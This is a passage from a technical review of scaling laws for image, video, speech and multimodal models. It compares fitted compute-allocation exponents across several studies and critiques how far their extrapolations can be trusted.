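where C is compute. The constant B is there because a model with almost no training guesses at random, and its error stays near chance until it has had enough compute to learn something. E stands for the mistakes that would remain with unlimited compute.

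They tested the formula on a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion pairs, about four times as many as in their longest runs. It predicted 79.6 percent accuracy, with a 95 percent interval of 78.8 to 80.4. Earlier researchers had trained such a model and measured 79.2 percent. The formula was less accurate for a MaMMUT model that the team trained on 12.8 billion pairs and released. It predicted 82.0 percent, with an interval of 81.5 to 82.6, but the model reached 80.3 percent.

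Repeated data may explain why the predictions missed. The dataset had 1.4 billion pairs, so both large models saw each pair about nine times, whereas the predictions are for data with little or no repetition. If so, the miss is weaker evidence against the formula, but a developer with the same dataset still could not have relied on the forecast. The intervals also cover only uncertainty in the fitted constants, not changes in training conditions.

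CLIP made fewer mistakes than MaMMUT at small compute budgets, but MaMMUT overtook it between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP on all three datasets that the team tried. Someone who had compared them only at 10^18 FLOP would have chosen CLIP, which does worse at scale. Nezhurina's results support a modified form of the law and a fairly short extrapolation. They provide little evidence about the Chinchilla exponents, because the main curve depends on total compute and has no separate terms for parameters and data.

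### Video

Henighan's video dataset was small, with 700,000 clips of about half a second each, or about 100 hours in total. Each clip was represented as 16 frames of 64 by 64 pixels and encoded as 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 2.9 billion tokens. The loss followed the fitted curve well, but half a second of low-resolution video contains little of what makes longer video hard to predict, such as a scene change or a person who leaves the frame and comes back.

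By extending the curves a long way, the team estimated that a model would need about 10^13 parameters and about 10^24 FLOP to get within a few nats of the floor on the last frame of a clip. They read the two figures from separate curves, and together the figures imply only about one training token for every 700 parameters, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter. The figures are therefore better read as a sign of how distant the floor was than as a plan for a model.

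Many video generators use diffusion, in which the model learns to remove random noise from a clip. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that these models also follow scaling laws. The best learning rate and batch size (the amount of data the model processes between parameter updates) change with model size and compute, so the study fits a rule for both before it relates loss to model size and compute. Otherwise, a badly chosen setting can make one model size look worse than another, as the length of Kaplan's warmup did for small text models.

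The study also counts compute differently. It uses

compute per token = (3/4) × N × (7 + n/d)

where n is the number of tokens in one input and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. When n equals d, this comes to 6N, the usual shortcut. But video inputs are long. If a model is 1,024 numbers wide and each input has 9,216 tokens, then n/d is 9 and the cost is 12N, twice as much. Because n/d falls as models get wider, a small model costs more per parameter than a large one for the same input. A researcher who used C ≈ 6ND would undercharge the small models and might conclude that video needs smaller models than it does.

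The diffusion study is further evidence that video loss follows a law of the same general form. But Henighan's exponent of 0.71 is a poor guide to dividing compute between model size and data for video, because of how the team obtained it.

### Speech

Three studies of speech each reach a different answer about how to divide compute. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) trained models with 20 million to 823 million parameters on recordings alone. A separate network turned each second of speech into 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 500, and the models predicted the next token. The longest runs used 100 tokens per parameter.

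Fitting the Chinchilla formula to speech models gave alpha = 0.25 and beta = 0.24. The allocation exponents are therefore about 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, nearly the same as for text. Both loss exponents are lower than in the text study used for comparison, where each was 0.35. Ten times the parameters removes about 44 percent of the parameter term in the loss for speech, compared with 55 percent for text. Speech is the clearest case of a single modality in which Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens holds but loss falls more slowly with scale.

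Cuervo and Marxer also merged common sequences of speech tokens into longer tokens, which shortened the training data from 10.9 billion tokens to 6.3 billion. Alpha fell to 0.15 and beta to 0.16, but the best split of compute between model size and data remained close to equal. So the loss exponents depend on how the tokenizer divides the sound, as Henighan's depended on resolution.

The speech models also learned language slowly. The fitted exponents imply that a gain on a grammar test requiring ten times the compute in a text model would require about 1,400 times the compute in a speech model. Ramapuram and colleagues think this may overstate the compute needed, because Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every compute budget.

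Manakul and colleagues trained their SODA models on a richer encoding, at 100 tokens per second of audio. Speech interleaved with its transcripts made up 95 percent of the training mixture and ordinary text the other 5 percent, so the data was not purely audio. They trained 64 models with 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters at seven compute budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then applied Hoffmann's IsoFLOP method. The best model size grew as C^0.367 and the best number of tokens as C^0.579, where C is the compute budget.

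These exponents should sum to 1, since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, but they sum to 0.946. A developer with ten times the compute who followed both exponents would use 2.3 times the parameters and 3.8 times the tokens, which takes only 8.8 times the compute. The exponents probably don't sum to 1 because the team fitted the two power laws separately. When the team fitted the Chinchilla formula to all 64 runs, it got exponents of 0.39 and 0.61, which do sum to 1. Khandelwal and colleagues nonetheless quote the original pair, rounded to 0.37 and 0.58, alongside their own audio exponents of 0.62 and 0.38, which come from a fit that includes mixed training.

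In both versions of the SODA result, data should grow faster than model size, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the compute budget. Manakul and colleagues project a best ratio of about 13 at 10^20 FLOP and 58 at 10^23. They suggest that audio tokens carry less information than text tokens, so a model needs more of them, but they also warn that their small budgets may have raised the exponent for data.

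They tested the formula on four larger models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The largest run took 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 40 times the highest budget used to fit the formula. All four models reached lower losses than the formula predicted. The two largest even had lower losses than it predicts for any split of their compute between parameters and tokens, although they were trained on more data than is optimal under the rule and went through it about four times.

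Manakul's team also drew a straight line through the best runs at each budget and extended it. The line underestimated the losses, which they expected because the large models were over-trained. It also had no floor, while the formula had one at 3.17 nats. The team lists a floor set too high as one possible reason the formula overestimated the losses. The SODA data fits the Chinchilla form closely within the original range (R² = 0.983), but the fit fails outside it.

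Ramapuram's team, at Apple, dispensed with discrete tokens. Their models work on a spectrogram, a record of how much energy a sound has at each pitch, with 80 frames per second. Given 10 seconds of speech, the model learns to remove noise from the next 30. The team filtered their collection down to 7 million hours of English conversation and trained models with 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters, at ten budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. The plain Chinchilla formula did not fit well enough, so they added an outer exponent:

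L(N, D) = E + (A/N^alpha + B/D^beta)^gamma

The average error fell below 5 percent only when the fit included gamma, which came out at 0.71, with alpha at 0.40 and beta at 0.56. Gamma does not affect the best split, because the values of N and D that minimise the bracket also minimise any positive power of it. The usual calculation therefore applies and gives exponents of about 0.59 for parameters and 0.41 for data, so parameters should grow faster than data, the opposite of SODA's result. Gamma does affect how fast the loss falls. When too few parameters limit the model, the excess loss falls as N^-0.28, not N^-0.40, so these values of alpha and beta can't be compared directly with those from a plain Chinchilla fit.

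At 10^21 FLOP the best ratio was 245 frames per parameter. A second of conversation takes 80 frames, or about four text tokens, so the team equate this with about 12 text tokens per parameter and conclude that their models use compute more efficiently than text models do. That conclusion does not follow, because the ratio describes how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, and a model with a low ratio could still improve slowly with each added unit of compute.

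They also found that the IsoFLOP curves flattened as budgets grew. The range of model sizes within 0.001 of the best loss widened by about two orders of magnitude, which they see as a chance to use much smaller models with little increase in loss. Part of the widening comes from the fixed tolerance. By the fitted formula, the best loss was about 0.0020 above the floor at 10^18 FLOP but only about 0.0006 above it at 10^21, the largest budget, so a tolerance of 0.001 there is greater than all the improvement that remains. If the loss above the floor is divided by its lowest value at each budget, the formula gives a curve of the same shape at every budget. A poor split between model size and data adds less loss at larger budgets because there is less loss left to remove. Whether a difference of 0.001 matters depends on how it affects the speech.

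The team then built a 16-billion-parameter model with a different design. They gave it 300 seconds of context and the output of Whisper, a speech-recognition network already trained on recordings and transcripts. Its loss was 0.0047, below the fitted floor, E, of 0.0055. This doesn't contradict the formula, which described another design with less information to work from, but it does show that E was not a limit set by speech itself.

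These differences matter more as forecasts cover larger increases in compute. If compute grows a thousandfold, Cuervo and Marxer's exponents imply a model about 30 times as large, SODA's about 13 times and Ramapuram's about 57 times. The three studies used different encodings, training tasks and data, so their results do not directly contradict one another, but there is no single settled scaling law for speech yet.

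The table lists the single-modality results and the two nearest cases that include text. A dash means the study did not hold out a larger run from its fit.

| Data and study | Training task | Model sizes | Exponents | Was a larger run predicted? | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Henighan and colleagues | Next token | About 10,000 to 1 billion parameters | alpha 0.13 to 0.24; a 0.64 to 0.75 | — | Form; a close to Kaplan's value for text |
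| Video, Henighan and colleagues | Next token | From about 10,000 parameters | alpha 0.24; a 0.71 | — | Form; a close to Kaplan's value for text |
| Images with captions, Nezhurina and colleagues | Matching captions (CLIP), and also writing them (MaMMUT) | 15 designs of each type | Fitted to error rate, not loss | CLIP yes, within 0.4 points; MaMMUT no, 1.7 points too high | Modified form; extrapolation in one of two cases |
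| Speech, Cuervo and Marxer | Next token | 20 million to 823 million parameters | alpha 0.25, beta 0.24; a 0.49, b 0.51 | — | Form and allocation exponents |
| Speech with transcripts and text, Manakul and colleagues | Next token | 77 million to 4.2 billion parameters | alpha 0.68, beta 0.44; a 0.37, b 0.58 | No, predicted losses too high | Form, within the fitted range |
| Speech, Ramapuram and colleagues | Removing noise | 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters | alpha 0.40, beta 0.56, gamma 0.71; a 0.59, b 0.41 | No comparable run; a new design went below the floor | Form, with an added exponent |

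## The view that mixed training follows nearly the same law as text

Studies of images, video or speech alone give exponents from 0.37 to 0.75 for how fast model size should grow with compute. Shukor and colleagues, at Apple and Sorbonne University, trained 457 models on images and text together and found nearly the same balance between model size and training data as Hoffmann's team had found for text. They concluded that native multimodal models scale much like language models, and that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates.

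### The Apple and Sorbonne experiments

The models had between 0.3 billion and 4 billion active parameters. In the standard training mixture, 45 percent of the data was captioned images, 45 percent was web documents with images among the text (interleaved documents), and 10 percent was plain text. Image patches made up about 54 percent of the tokens, and the team counted them in D along with the text tokens. After each run, the team measured the model's loss on held-out text from each of the three kinds of data and averaged the results. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to the averages from all the runs.

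For early-fusion models, the fit gave alpha = 0.301 and beta = 0.335. The team used the formula to find the best model size and number of training tokens at many compute budgets, C. The best model size grew as C^0.526 and the best number of tokens grew as C^0.473. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 3.4 times as large, trained on about 3.0 times as many tokens.

| Design and loss | Floor (E) | alpha | beta | a | b | Exponent of total loss in compute |
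|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, plain text | 2.22 | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.525 | 0.477 | −0.042 |
| Early fusion, captions | 1.57 | 0.311 | 0.339 | 0.520 | 0.479 | −0.061 |
| Early fusion, interleaved | 1.97 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.532 | 0.468 | −0.046 |
| Early fusion, average | 1.90 | 0.301 | 0.335 | 0.526 | 0.473 | −0.049 |
| Late fusion, average | 1.89 | 0.290 | 0.338 | 0.636 | 0.462 | −0.049 |
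| Mixture-of-experts, average | 2.16 | 0.710 | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.656 | −0.047 |

Shukor's team compare the early-fusion average, 0.526 for model size and 0.473 for data, with the 0.46 and 0.54 from Hoffmann's third method. They argue that equal growth holds even more strongly for multimodal models, because 0.526 and 0.473 are closer together, and that the best multimodal model is larger than the best text model for the same budget, because 0.526 is higher than 0.46. Both arguments rely on Hoffmann's faulty fit. Besiroglu's corrected exponents for text are 0.51 and 0.49, so multimodal and text training match more closely than Shukor's team thought. The correction also removes most of the evidence that multimodal models should be larger, which exponents alone couldn't show anyway.

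The team also point out that total loss fell as C^−0.049, almost the same as the C^−0.048 reported for GPT-3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both exponents come from power laws with no separate term for the irreducible loss, or floor, so its size affects them. Shukor and colleagues' exponents imply that ten times the compute cuts the loss on captions by about 13 percent and the loss on plain text by only 9 percent. Yet alpha and beta are almost identical for the two, and the fitted formulas imply that the loss above the floor falls by about 31 percent in both. Captions seem to improve faster mainly because the floor is a smaller share of their loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a similar figure, 34 percent, for text-only training. The loss exponents therefore seem to hold as well as the allocation exponents for these three kinds of text prediction, which supports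 the view better than the comparison with GPT-3 does.

The exponents are reported to three decimal places but are less certain than that. When the team refitted the law to 100 random resamples of their runs, a averaged 0.543 with a standard deviation of 0.088. They attribute the spread mostly to alpha, which is hard to estimate from only a few model sizes. A true value of 0.5 would fit these results easily, but so would 0.46 or 0.6, and Kaplan's 0.73 is only about two standard deviations from the average.

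Although the law accurately predicted the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model, it could still be wrong about the best split, because loss changes very little near that split.

Late fusion made little difference to how fast the loss fell. Early-fusion models had slightly lower loss at small sizes, but the gap closed as the models grew. They also trained faster and used less memory. The published a of 0.636 for late fusion would mean a shift towards larger models, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. a and b should sum to about 1, but here they sum to 1.10. Shukor and colleagues also report that the best ratio of parameters to tokens grew as C^0.076, which together with b = 0.462 implies an a of about 0.54. The fitted alpha and beta also give 0.54, if one ignores the separate cost of the vision encoder. The best balance between parameters and tokens is therefore probably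 similar for late and early fusion.

### Changing the proportions of images and text

If the law depended heavily on the data's content, different mixtures should give different exponents. Shukor's team trained 76 early-fusion models on each of four mixtures and fitted the law to each set separately.

| Captions / interleaved / text (%) | Image tokens per text token | a | b | Exponent of total loss in compute |
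|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 1.19 | 0.527 | 0.474 | −0.0492 |
| 40 / 20 / 40 | 0.65 | 0.518 | 0.486 | −0.0486 |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 0.59 | 0.572 | 0.428 | −0.0463 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.423 | −0.0488 |

If compute grows a thousandfold, the lowest a implies a model about 36 times as large, and the highest about 56 times. The team suggest that when image tokens are common, longer training lowers the loss faster than a larger model does. But the value of a does not closely follow the share of image tokens. The first mixture has nearly twice as many image tokens per text token as the second, yet its a is slightly higher. All four values lie within one standard deviation of the resampled average, so the differences may be noise.

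A second Apple study makes noise more likely. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the mixture into the formula itself. They call each source of data a domain and write h1, h2 and so on for the share of training data from each. The simpler of their two laws is

L = E + 1/(K1 × h1^g1 + K2 × h2^g2 + ...) + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

The constants K and g describe how much each domain helps with the loss in question. The second term shrinks as the mixture includes more of the data that helps, and the last two terms are the same as in the Chinchilla formula. In this version, the mixture raises or lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale, so it doesn't affect the best split between parameters and tokens. In the other version, called the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture. The best number of tokens per parameter can then change with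 the mixture, but the mixture doesn't change the rates at which parameters and tokens should grow, because alpha and beta stay fixed.

The team also tried letting alpha and beta vary with the mixture. For multimodal models, this gave an average error of 0.60 percent on larger runs, slightly worse than the joint law's 0.58 percent. The error fell from 1.30 to 1.21 percent for text models and from 2.21 to 2.04 percent for vision models. So one pair of exponents worked about as well across many proportions of images and text as exponents that varied with the mixture. Each domain's loss still has its own fit, so this doesn't show that every kind of loss has the same exponents.

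To fit the multimodal law, the team trained models with 106 million to 932 million parameters on 20 billion to 100 billion tokens, with at least 30 mixtures at each size. They kept the learning rate constant so they could use measurements from several points in one run. The law has many constants, and an ordinary search can settle on a poor set, so they started from random values and used an algorithm that jumps between candidate solutions. About ten mixtures were enough to fit the law accurately.

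They then predicted the losses of models with 2.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on mixtures they had not used in the fit. The joint law's average error was 0.37 percent on plain text, 0.42 percent on interleaved documents and 0.95 percent on captions. The 8-billion-parameter model was almost nine times the size of the largest model in the fit, a much longer extrapolation in size than in the first study. The extrapolation in data was short, since the test runs stopped at 160 billion tokens.

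Results varied more in other tests. For text models with up to 7 billion parameters, the simpler law's error ranged from 0.31 percent on a collection of web pages to 4.45 percent on Wikipedia. For vision models trained on captioned images, both laws were off by about 6 percent on machine-written captions.

The law also gives the mixture with the lowest average loss. Multimodal models trained on mixtures chosen this way had lower losses than models trained on equal shares or on mixtures from earlier work. According to the joint law, larger models benefit from a higher share of plain text, and interleaved documents matter less as the number of tokens grows. But the simpler law, which gives the same mixture at every scale, did about as well.

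### What happens to the vision encoder

A late-fusion model has two sets of parameters, one in the vision encoder and one in the language model, but the Chinchilla formula has a single parameter count, N. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how the two should grow in *NaViL*. They combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with vision encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion, trained them on captioned images and measured the loss on held-out captions.

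With the encoder fixed at 600 million parameters, the loss fell by about the same amount each time the language model grew by the same factor. Tian's team consider this consistent with the usual law for text. A power law with a floor predicts that each reduction will be smaller than the last, but three model sizes are too few to tell the two patterns apart. The study also did not fit parameters and tokens jointly, so it gives no values for a and b.

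Enlarging the encoder lowered the loss by less and less. Tian's team defined the best encoder as the smallest one for which doubling its size would lower the loss by less than 1 percent of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. The best encoder size rose in a straight line with the size of the language model on logarithmic axes. They conclude that the encoder and language model should grow together, and that the common practice of using the same encoder for language models of every size is wasteful. They tested models only up to 9 billion parameters.

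Their models also differed from Shukor's because they started from finished language models. A model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much multimodal data to reach a comparable loss. Shukor and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a language model with about 1 billion parameters that had already trained on over 2 trillion tokens of text. Their from-scratch model caught up on captions in fewer than 100 billion tokens, but they estimate that it may need up to a trillion on text and interleaved documents. The near-equal split applies to training from scratch, whereas a developer who starts from a finished language model has already chosen its size and used much of the compute.

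Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared mixture-of-experts models with and without a vision encoder. The models came in 11 sizes, with 71 million to 2.4 billion active parameters. One version had a pretrained encoder of about 400 million parameters, and the other received image patches almost directly. Half of the training data was plain text and half was multimodal. They used Hoffmann's IsoFLOP method but measured model size as the compute the main model uses per token, which is roughly proportional to its active parameters.

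On plain text, the best model size grew at almost the same rate with the encoder (C^0.422) as without it (C^0.427). But for text that accompanies images, the exponent rose from 0.464 with the encoder to 0.570 without it, and the 80 percent ranges (0.458 to 0.472 and 0.546 to 0.595) do not overlap. Chen's team think the main model needs more capacity when it also has to learn to process images. The difference between the exponents is a problem for the idea of one law for mixed training, because both versions used the same data and type of loss and differed only in design.

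The encoder's advantage shrank as compute grew. At the largest multimodal budget, 10^21 FLOP, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss as models with the encoder. Their loss above the floor fell with compute C as C^−0.38, compared with C^−0.30 for models with the encoder. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 1.2 × 10^22 if developers train each model on five times the optimal number of tokens. Encoder-free models would catch up soonest on science and mathematics problems and on charts, and much later on captions, screenshots of software and reading text in images, which depend more on fine visual detail.

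No one has observed this crossing. When Chen and colleagues fitted the curves only to budgets up to 4 × 10^20 FLOP and predicted the loss at 10^21, the prediction was almost exact for the encoder-free models and 2.2 percent off for the models with an encoder. At 10^21 FLOP, the full fit puts the loss above the floor only about 15 percent higher without the encoder, so a 2.2 percent error could shift the crossing noticeably.

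Chen's team also kept the encoder at 400 million parameters as the main model grew. If Tian's team are right that the best encoder size grows with the language model, the encoders in Chen's larger models were too small, which may explain part of the catching up. The encoders in Shukor's late-fusion models grew with the rest of the model but started untrained, and those models had no lead over early fusion.

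The result also depends on whether compute includes the encoder's own processing, which Chen's main figures leave out. Including it lowers a for the encoder-based models from 0.464 to 0.273, because the encoder adds a fixed amount of compute to every token and the total therefore grows more slowly than the main model does. The crossing would then come no later than in the main estimate, since only models with an encoder use the extra compute.

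### Limits of the evidence

Shukor's native multimodal models produce only text, and Chen's team excluded image tokens from the loss, so most of this evidence concerns models that interpret images rather than generate them. The vision models in the data-mixture study are a partial exception because they learn to predict both image tokens and text. But Shukor and colleagues give no separate law for the image tokens, and the study's predictions were less accurate for these models than for the text or multimodal ones. Studies that fit vision loss separately find a different balance between model size and data.

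Averaging the three losses could also hide differences. If captions needed an a of 0.4 and plain text 0.6, the average might still be near 0.5. The separate fits rule this out for Shukor's early-fusion models, since their values range only from 0.520 to 0.532. But the mixture is fixed within each fit, so image and text tokens always increase at the same rate. The fitted b describes how fast the whole mixture should grow, and can't show whether increasing images faster than text would work better. The data-mixture study comes closer to testing this, and found only small benefits from changing the mixture with scale, but again only for predicting text.

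The experiments are also far smaller than the training runs that forecasters care about. Training a model with 3.35 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, about the upper limit of both in Shukor's dense early-fusion runs, takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP. Chen's team estimate that Kimi K2.5, a recent flagship model, took about 10^25 FLOP, more than a thousand times as much. If compute grows a thousandfold, the optimal model size grows 23-fold when the exponent a is one standard deviation below the resampled average, and 78-fold when it is one standard deviation above.

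The clearest exception to the view comes from the native multimodal study, in which Shukor's team also trained sparse mixture-of-experts models with eight experts, one of which is active for each token. These reached lower losses than dense models with the same number of active parameters, and their loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate. But the best number of active parameters grew only as C^0.361, while the best number of tokens grew as C^0.656. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would make the dense model about 38 times as large and train it on 26 times the tokens, but would give the sparse model only 12 times the active parameters and 93 times the tokens. The team tested only one arrangement of experts and warns that others may behave differently. Chen's models activate 8 of 256 experts plus one that is always on. On plain text, their best number of tokens also grew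 faster than their best size, though the difference was smaller. On multimodal data, the best size of the encoder-free models grew faster than the best number of tokens. Equal growth therefore describes Shukor's dense models reasonably well, but sparse models need to be measured separately.

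## The view that each kind of data needs its own balance of model size and data

Most of the evidence for a single balance comes from models that take in images but produce only text. Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained models that also generate images, and reported in March 2026 that text and images need different balances. As compute increased, the best model size and the best number of tokens for text grew at nearly the same rate, as in the Chinchilla rule. For images, the best number of tokens grew much faster than the best model size. If this is right, no single rule can divide compute well for a model that generates both, and the difference between the two balances widens as models grow.

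### Two optima in one model

The models predict text one token at a time, but they learn images by removing noise. By default, a frozen encoder called SigLIP 2 turns each picture into 256 lists of numbers, one per patch. The training program then draws a random number t between 0 and 1 and blends the picture with random noise:

noisy image = (1 − t) × noise + t × clean image

When t is near 0, the input is almost pure noise, so the model has to rely on the caption or earlier video frames. When t is near 1, the input already contains most of the picture. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it in 25 steps.

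Tong's team trained each model on both text and image losses but measured the two losses separately on held-out data. Hoffmann's IsoFLOP method then gave two curves at each compute budget, one for text loss and one for image loss, whose lowest points could fall at different model sizes. The losses are in different units, but that doesn't affect the model size at which each is lowest, so the method can still compare the best split of compute between model size and data for text and for images.

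In dense models, the best model size for text grew as C^0.47 and the best number of tokens as C^0.53, where C is compute. For images, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 26 times as large for text and about 13 times as large for images.

### From a factor of 2 to a factor of 51

At equal compute, then, the two best model sizes drift apart by only a factor of two for every thousandfold increase. The gap looks far larger at equal model size, which is the comparison Tong and colleagues make. If the best model size N grows as C^a, then C grows as N^(1/a). Putting this into D ∝ C^b, where D is the best number of tokens, gives

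D ∝ N^(b/a)

The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, for text and 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70, for images. The ratio of tokens needed for images to tokens needed for text therefore grows as about N^0.57. It rises 14-fold from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold from 1 billion to 1 trillion.

These multiples are relative to what each kind of data needs at 1 billion parameters, which can't be calculated from the exponents. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion tokens of each. A trillion-parameter model would then need about 48 trillion tokens of text and about 2,600 trillion of images. Training on that many image tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, more than a thousand times what Chen's team estimate for Kimi K2.5. Tong's team give no figure, but they conclude that training a model of this size on the optimal amount of image data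 would take more compute and data than developers now use to train language models.

They describe the result as a dilemma in which a developer either trains too little on images or wastes compute by training too long on text. That is true if text and images stay in fixed proportions, but a developer could also raise the share of images as the model grows. This would avoid the wasted text training, though the image tokens would still require compute. In the example above, text would make up less than 2 percent of the data. Such a lopsided mixture could change both losses in ways that the fitted exponents don't predict.

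The trillion-parameter figure is also a very long extrapolation. The largest budget for which Tong and colleagues report results is 10^21 FLOP, and the Chinchilla rule puts the best text model for that budget at about 2.9 billion parameters. A trillion parameters is more than 300 times as many. Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than the 51-fold figure. If the true values of a were 0.44 for text and 0.40 for images, each 0.03 from the published figure, the 51-fold rise would shrink to about 5-fold. If both errors went the other way, it would be about 670-fold. An error of 0.03 would not be surprising, since Shukor's team found a standard deviation of 0.088 when they resampled their own runs.

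The image exponents may also depend on how the images are encoded. SigLIP 2, which was trained before the experiments began, does part of the work of interpreting a picture, and N does not count its parameters. A separate experiment showed that the benefit of extra parameters depends partly on the encoder. Tong's team added experts to a mixture-of-experts model while keeping the computation per token fixed. The image loss kept falling with SigLIP 2 but levelled off with the encoder from FLUX.1, an image generator.

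The weights on the two losses could matter too. When the team replaced their fixed weights with ones that adjust during training, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but perplexity on text (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. If changing the weights can improve one task while worsening the other at a single model size, it may also change which model size is best for each task.

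### Why sparse models narrow the gap

Tong and colleagues repeated the analysis with mixture-of-experts models that used one-sixteenth of their experts for each token, and counted only the active parameters. The exponents for model size and tokens were 0.41 and 0.59 for text, and 0.36 and 0.64 for images. The difference between the model-size exponents for text and images was 0.05, down from 0.10 in the dense models. By the same calculation as before, images' need for data relative to text would rise about 10-fold between 1 billion and a trillion active parameters, compared with 51-fold under the dense fit.

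Almost all of this change comes from text, whose token exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the exponent for images barely moved. Sparse models therefore bring the two optima closer by increasing the amount of data needed for text, while images need as much as before. If model size grows a thousandfold, the best number of text tokens grows about 2,400-fold in the dense fit and about 21,000-fold in the sparse one. Tong's team present sparsity as a way to reconcile the two kinds of data and suggest that adding more experts would close more of the gap. For a developer already short of text, though, closing the gap this way would make the shortage worse.

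The team also looked at how a sparse model divides its experts between text and images. They trained a model with 256 experts in each sparse layer on a trillion tokens, half of them text. They labelled an expert as a text expert if the router chose it more than three times as often for text as for images, and as an image expert if the reverse was true. Text experts greatly outnumbered image experts, although the training procedure discouraged uneven use. This fits the idea that text benefits more from extra parameters, but the support is only indirect, because a count of experts doesn't show how much the image loss would fall if images had more of them.

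### Separate fits at Tencent

In a paper first published in July 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong also fitted separate optima. Their models produce only text, so both losses measure text prediction, one on plain text and the other on the text in captioned images and illustrated documents. They trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for each text token).

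The best model size for plain text grew with compute C as roughly C^0.65, whatever the mixture. For multimodal data, the exponent fell from 0.686 at the lowest ratio to 0.622 at the highest. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be about 89 times as large for plain text. For multimodal data, it would be 114 times as large at the lowest ratio and 73 times as large at the highest.

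At the lowest mixture ratio, multimodal data needs faster growth in model size than plain text does, but at the highest ratio it needs slightly faster growth in data. Even at the highest ratio, applying Tong's calculation to these exponents gives only about a 1.6-fold rise in the need for multimodal tokens relative to text as the model grows a thousandfold.

The first version of the paper claimed that the multimodal balance was highly sensitive to the mixture. A revision in October 2026 calls the shift modest, which is the better description. In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two methods on the same runs to estimate the exponent for plain text. The IsoFLOP method gave 0.649 and the lower envelope of the training curves gave 0.578. This difference of 0.071 is slightly larger than the 0.064 by which the multimodal exponent moved when the ratio tripled.

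The shift could also come from fitting the loss curves over different ranges of compute. A model trained at the lowest ratio processes a third as many multimodal tokens as one trained at the highest, so its loss curve stops at about a third of the multimodal compute. If the exponent changes with scale, the fits could differ even if the mixture had no effect.

The follow-up gives stronger evidence that text keeps its own balance. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received real images or blank padding of the same length. The exponent for plain text was 0.649 with images and 0.645 with padding, and the envelope method gave 0.578 for both. The text losses were also almost the same. The content of the images evidently had no effect on the best split of compute between model size and data for text, at least in a mixture where multimodal data made up 23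 percent of the tokens.

The padding experiment also bears on whether images need more data. Removing the images raised the loss on the accompanying text by 3.35 percent at the smallest budget and 8.09 percent at the largest, with model size suited to each budget. Across all the runs, this increase in loss grew roughly as N^0.212 × D^0.301, where D is the number of multimodal tokens. Doubling the tokens therefore increased the benefit of images by about 23 percent, and doubling the parameters by about 16 percent. This agrees with Tong's result but is weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues describe the fit as a summary of the tested models, and it measures how much images help with predicting text, not how well a model predicts images.

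A larger problem with combining the studies is that they disagree about text. Wu's team put the model-size exponent for text near 0.65 in sparse models, and Tong's team put it at 0.41. That difference is more than twice the largest gap Tong's team found between text and images. Comparing the text exponent from one study with the image exponent from the other would mostly measure the difference in method, so only comparisons within a study reveal much about the modalities.

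### A model of text, images and speech that needs eight times the data

Bethune, Turrisi and colleagues (2026), in *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models*, fitted a single scaling law to a model of three modalities. Their training data was one third plain text, one third captioned images and one third transcribed speech, all converted to tokens. They used masked diffusion, in which the training program hides a random share of the tokens and the model fills them in from the context on both sides. The team, mostly at Apple, trained 262 models at 24 budgets between 5 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP.

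The plain Chinchilla formula did not describe the losses well enough, so they went back to the form that Kaplan's team had used and added a floor:

L = E + (A/N^p + B/D)^q

The fit gave p of about 0.84 and q of about 0.17, with an average error of 0.5 percent. Like the outer exponent in Ramapuram's speech law, q doesn't affect the best split. The best model size grew as C^0.55 and the best number of tokens as C^0.45, or in terms of model size,

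D = 7754 × N^0.84

Bethune and colleagues calculate that a 3-billion-parameter model needs at least 480 billion tokens, eight times the 60 billion that the Chinchilla rule recommends. (Putting 3 billion into the published formula gives about 700 billion. The difference may come from rounding the exponent or from the embeddings, which the fit leaves out of N.)

This law departs from Chinchilla in a different way from the one Tong's team report. Its exponents are close to equal, but its constant, 7754, is unusual. The number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of parameters, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as models get larger. Starting from 480 billion tokens at 3 billion parameters, the law implies roughly 60 trillion tokens at a trillion parameters, about three times the Chinchilla figure. The gap with Chinchilla therefore narrows with scale, whereas Tong's gap between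 images and text widens.

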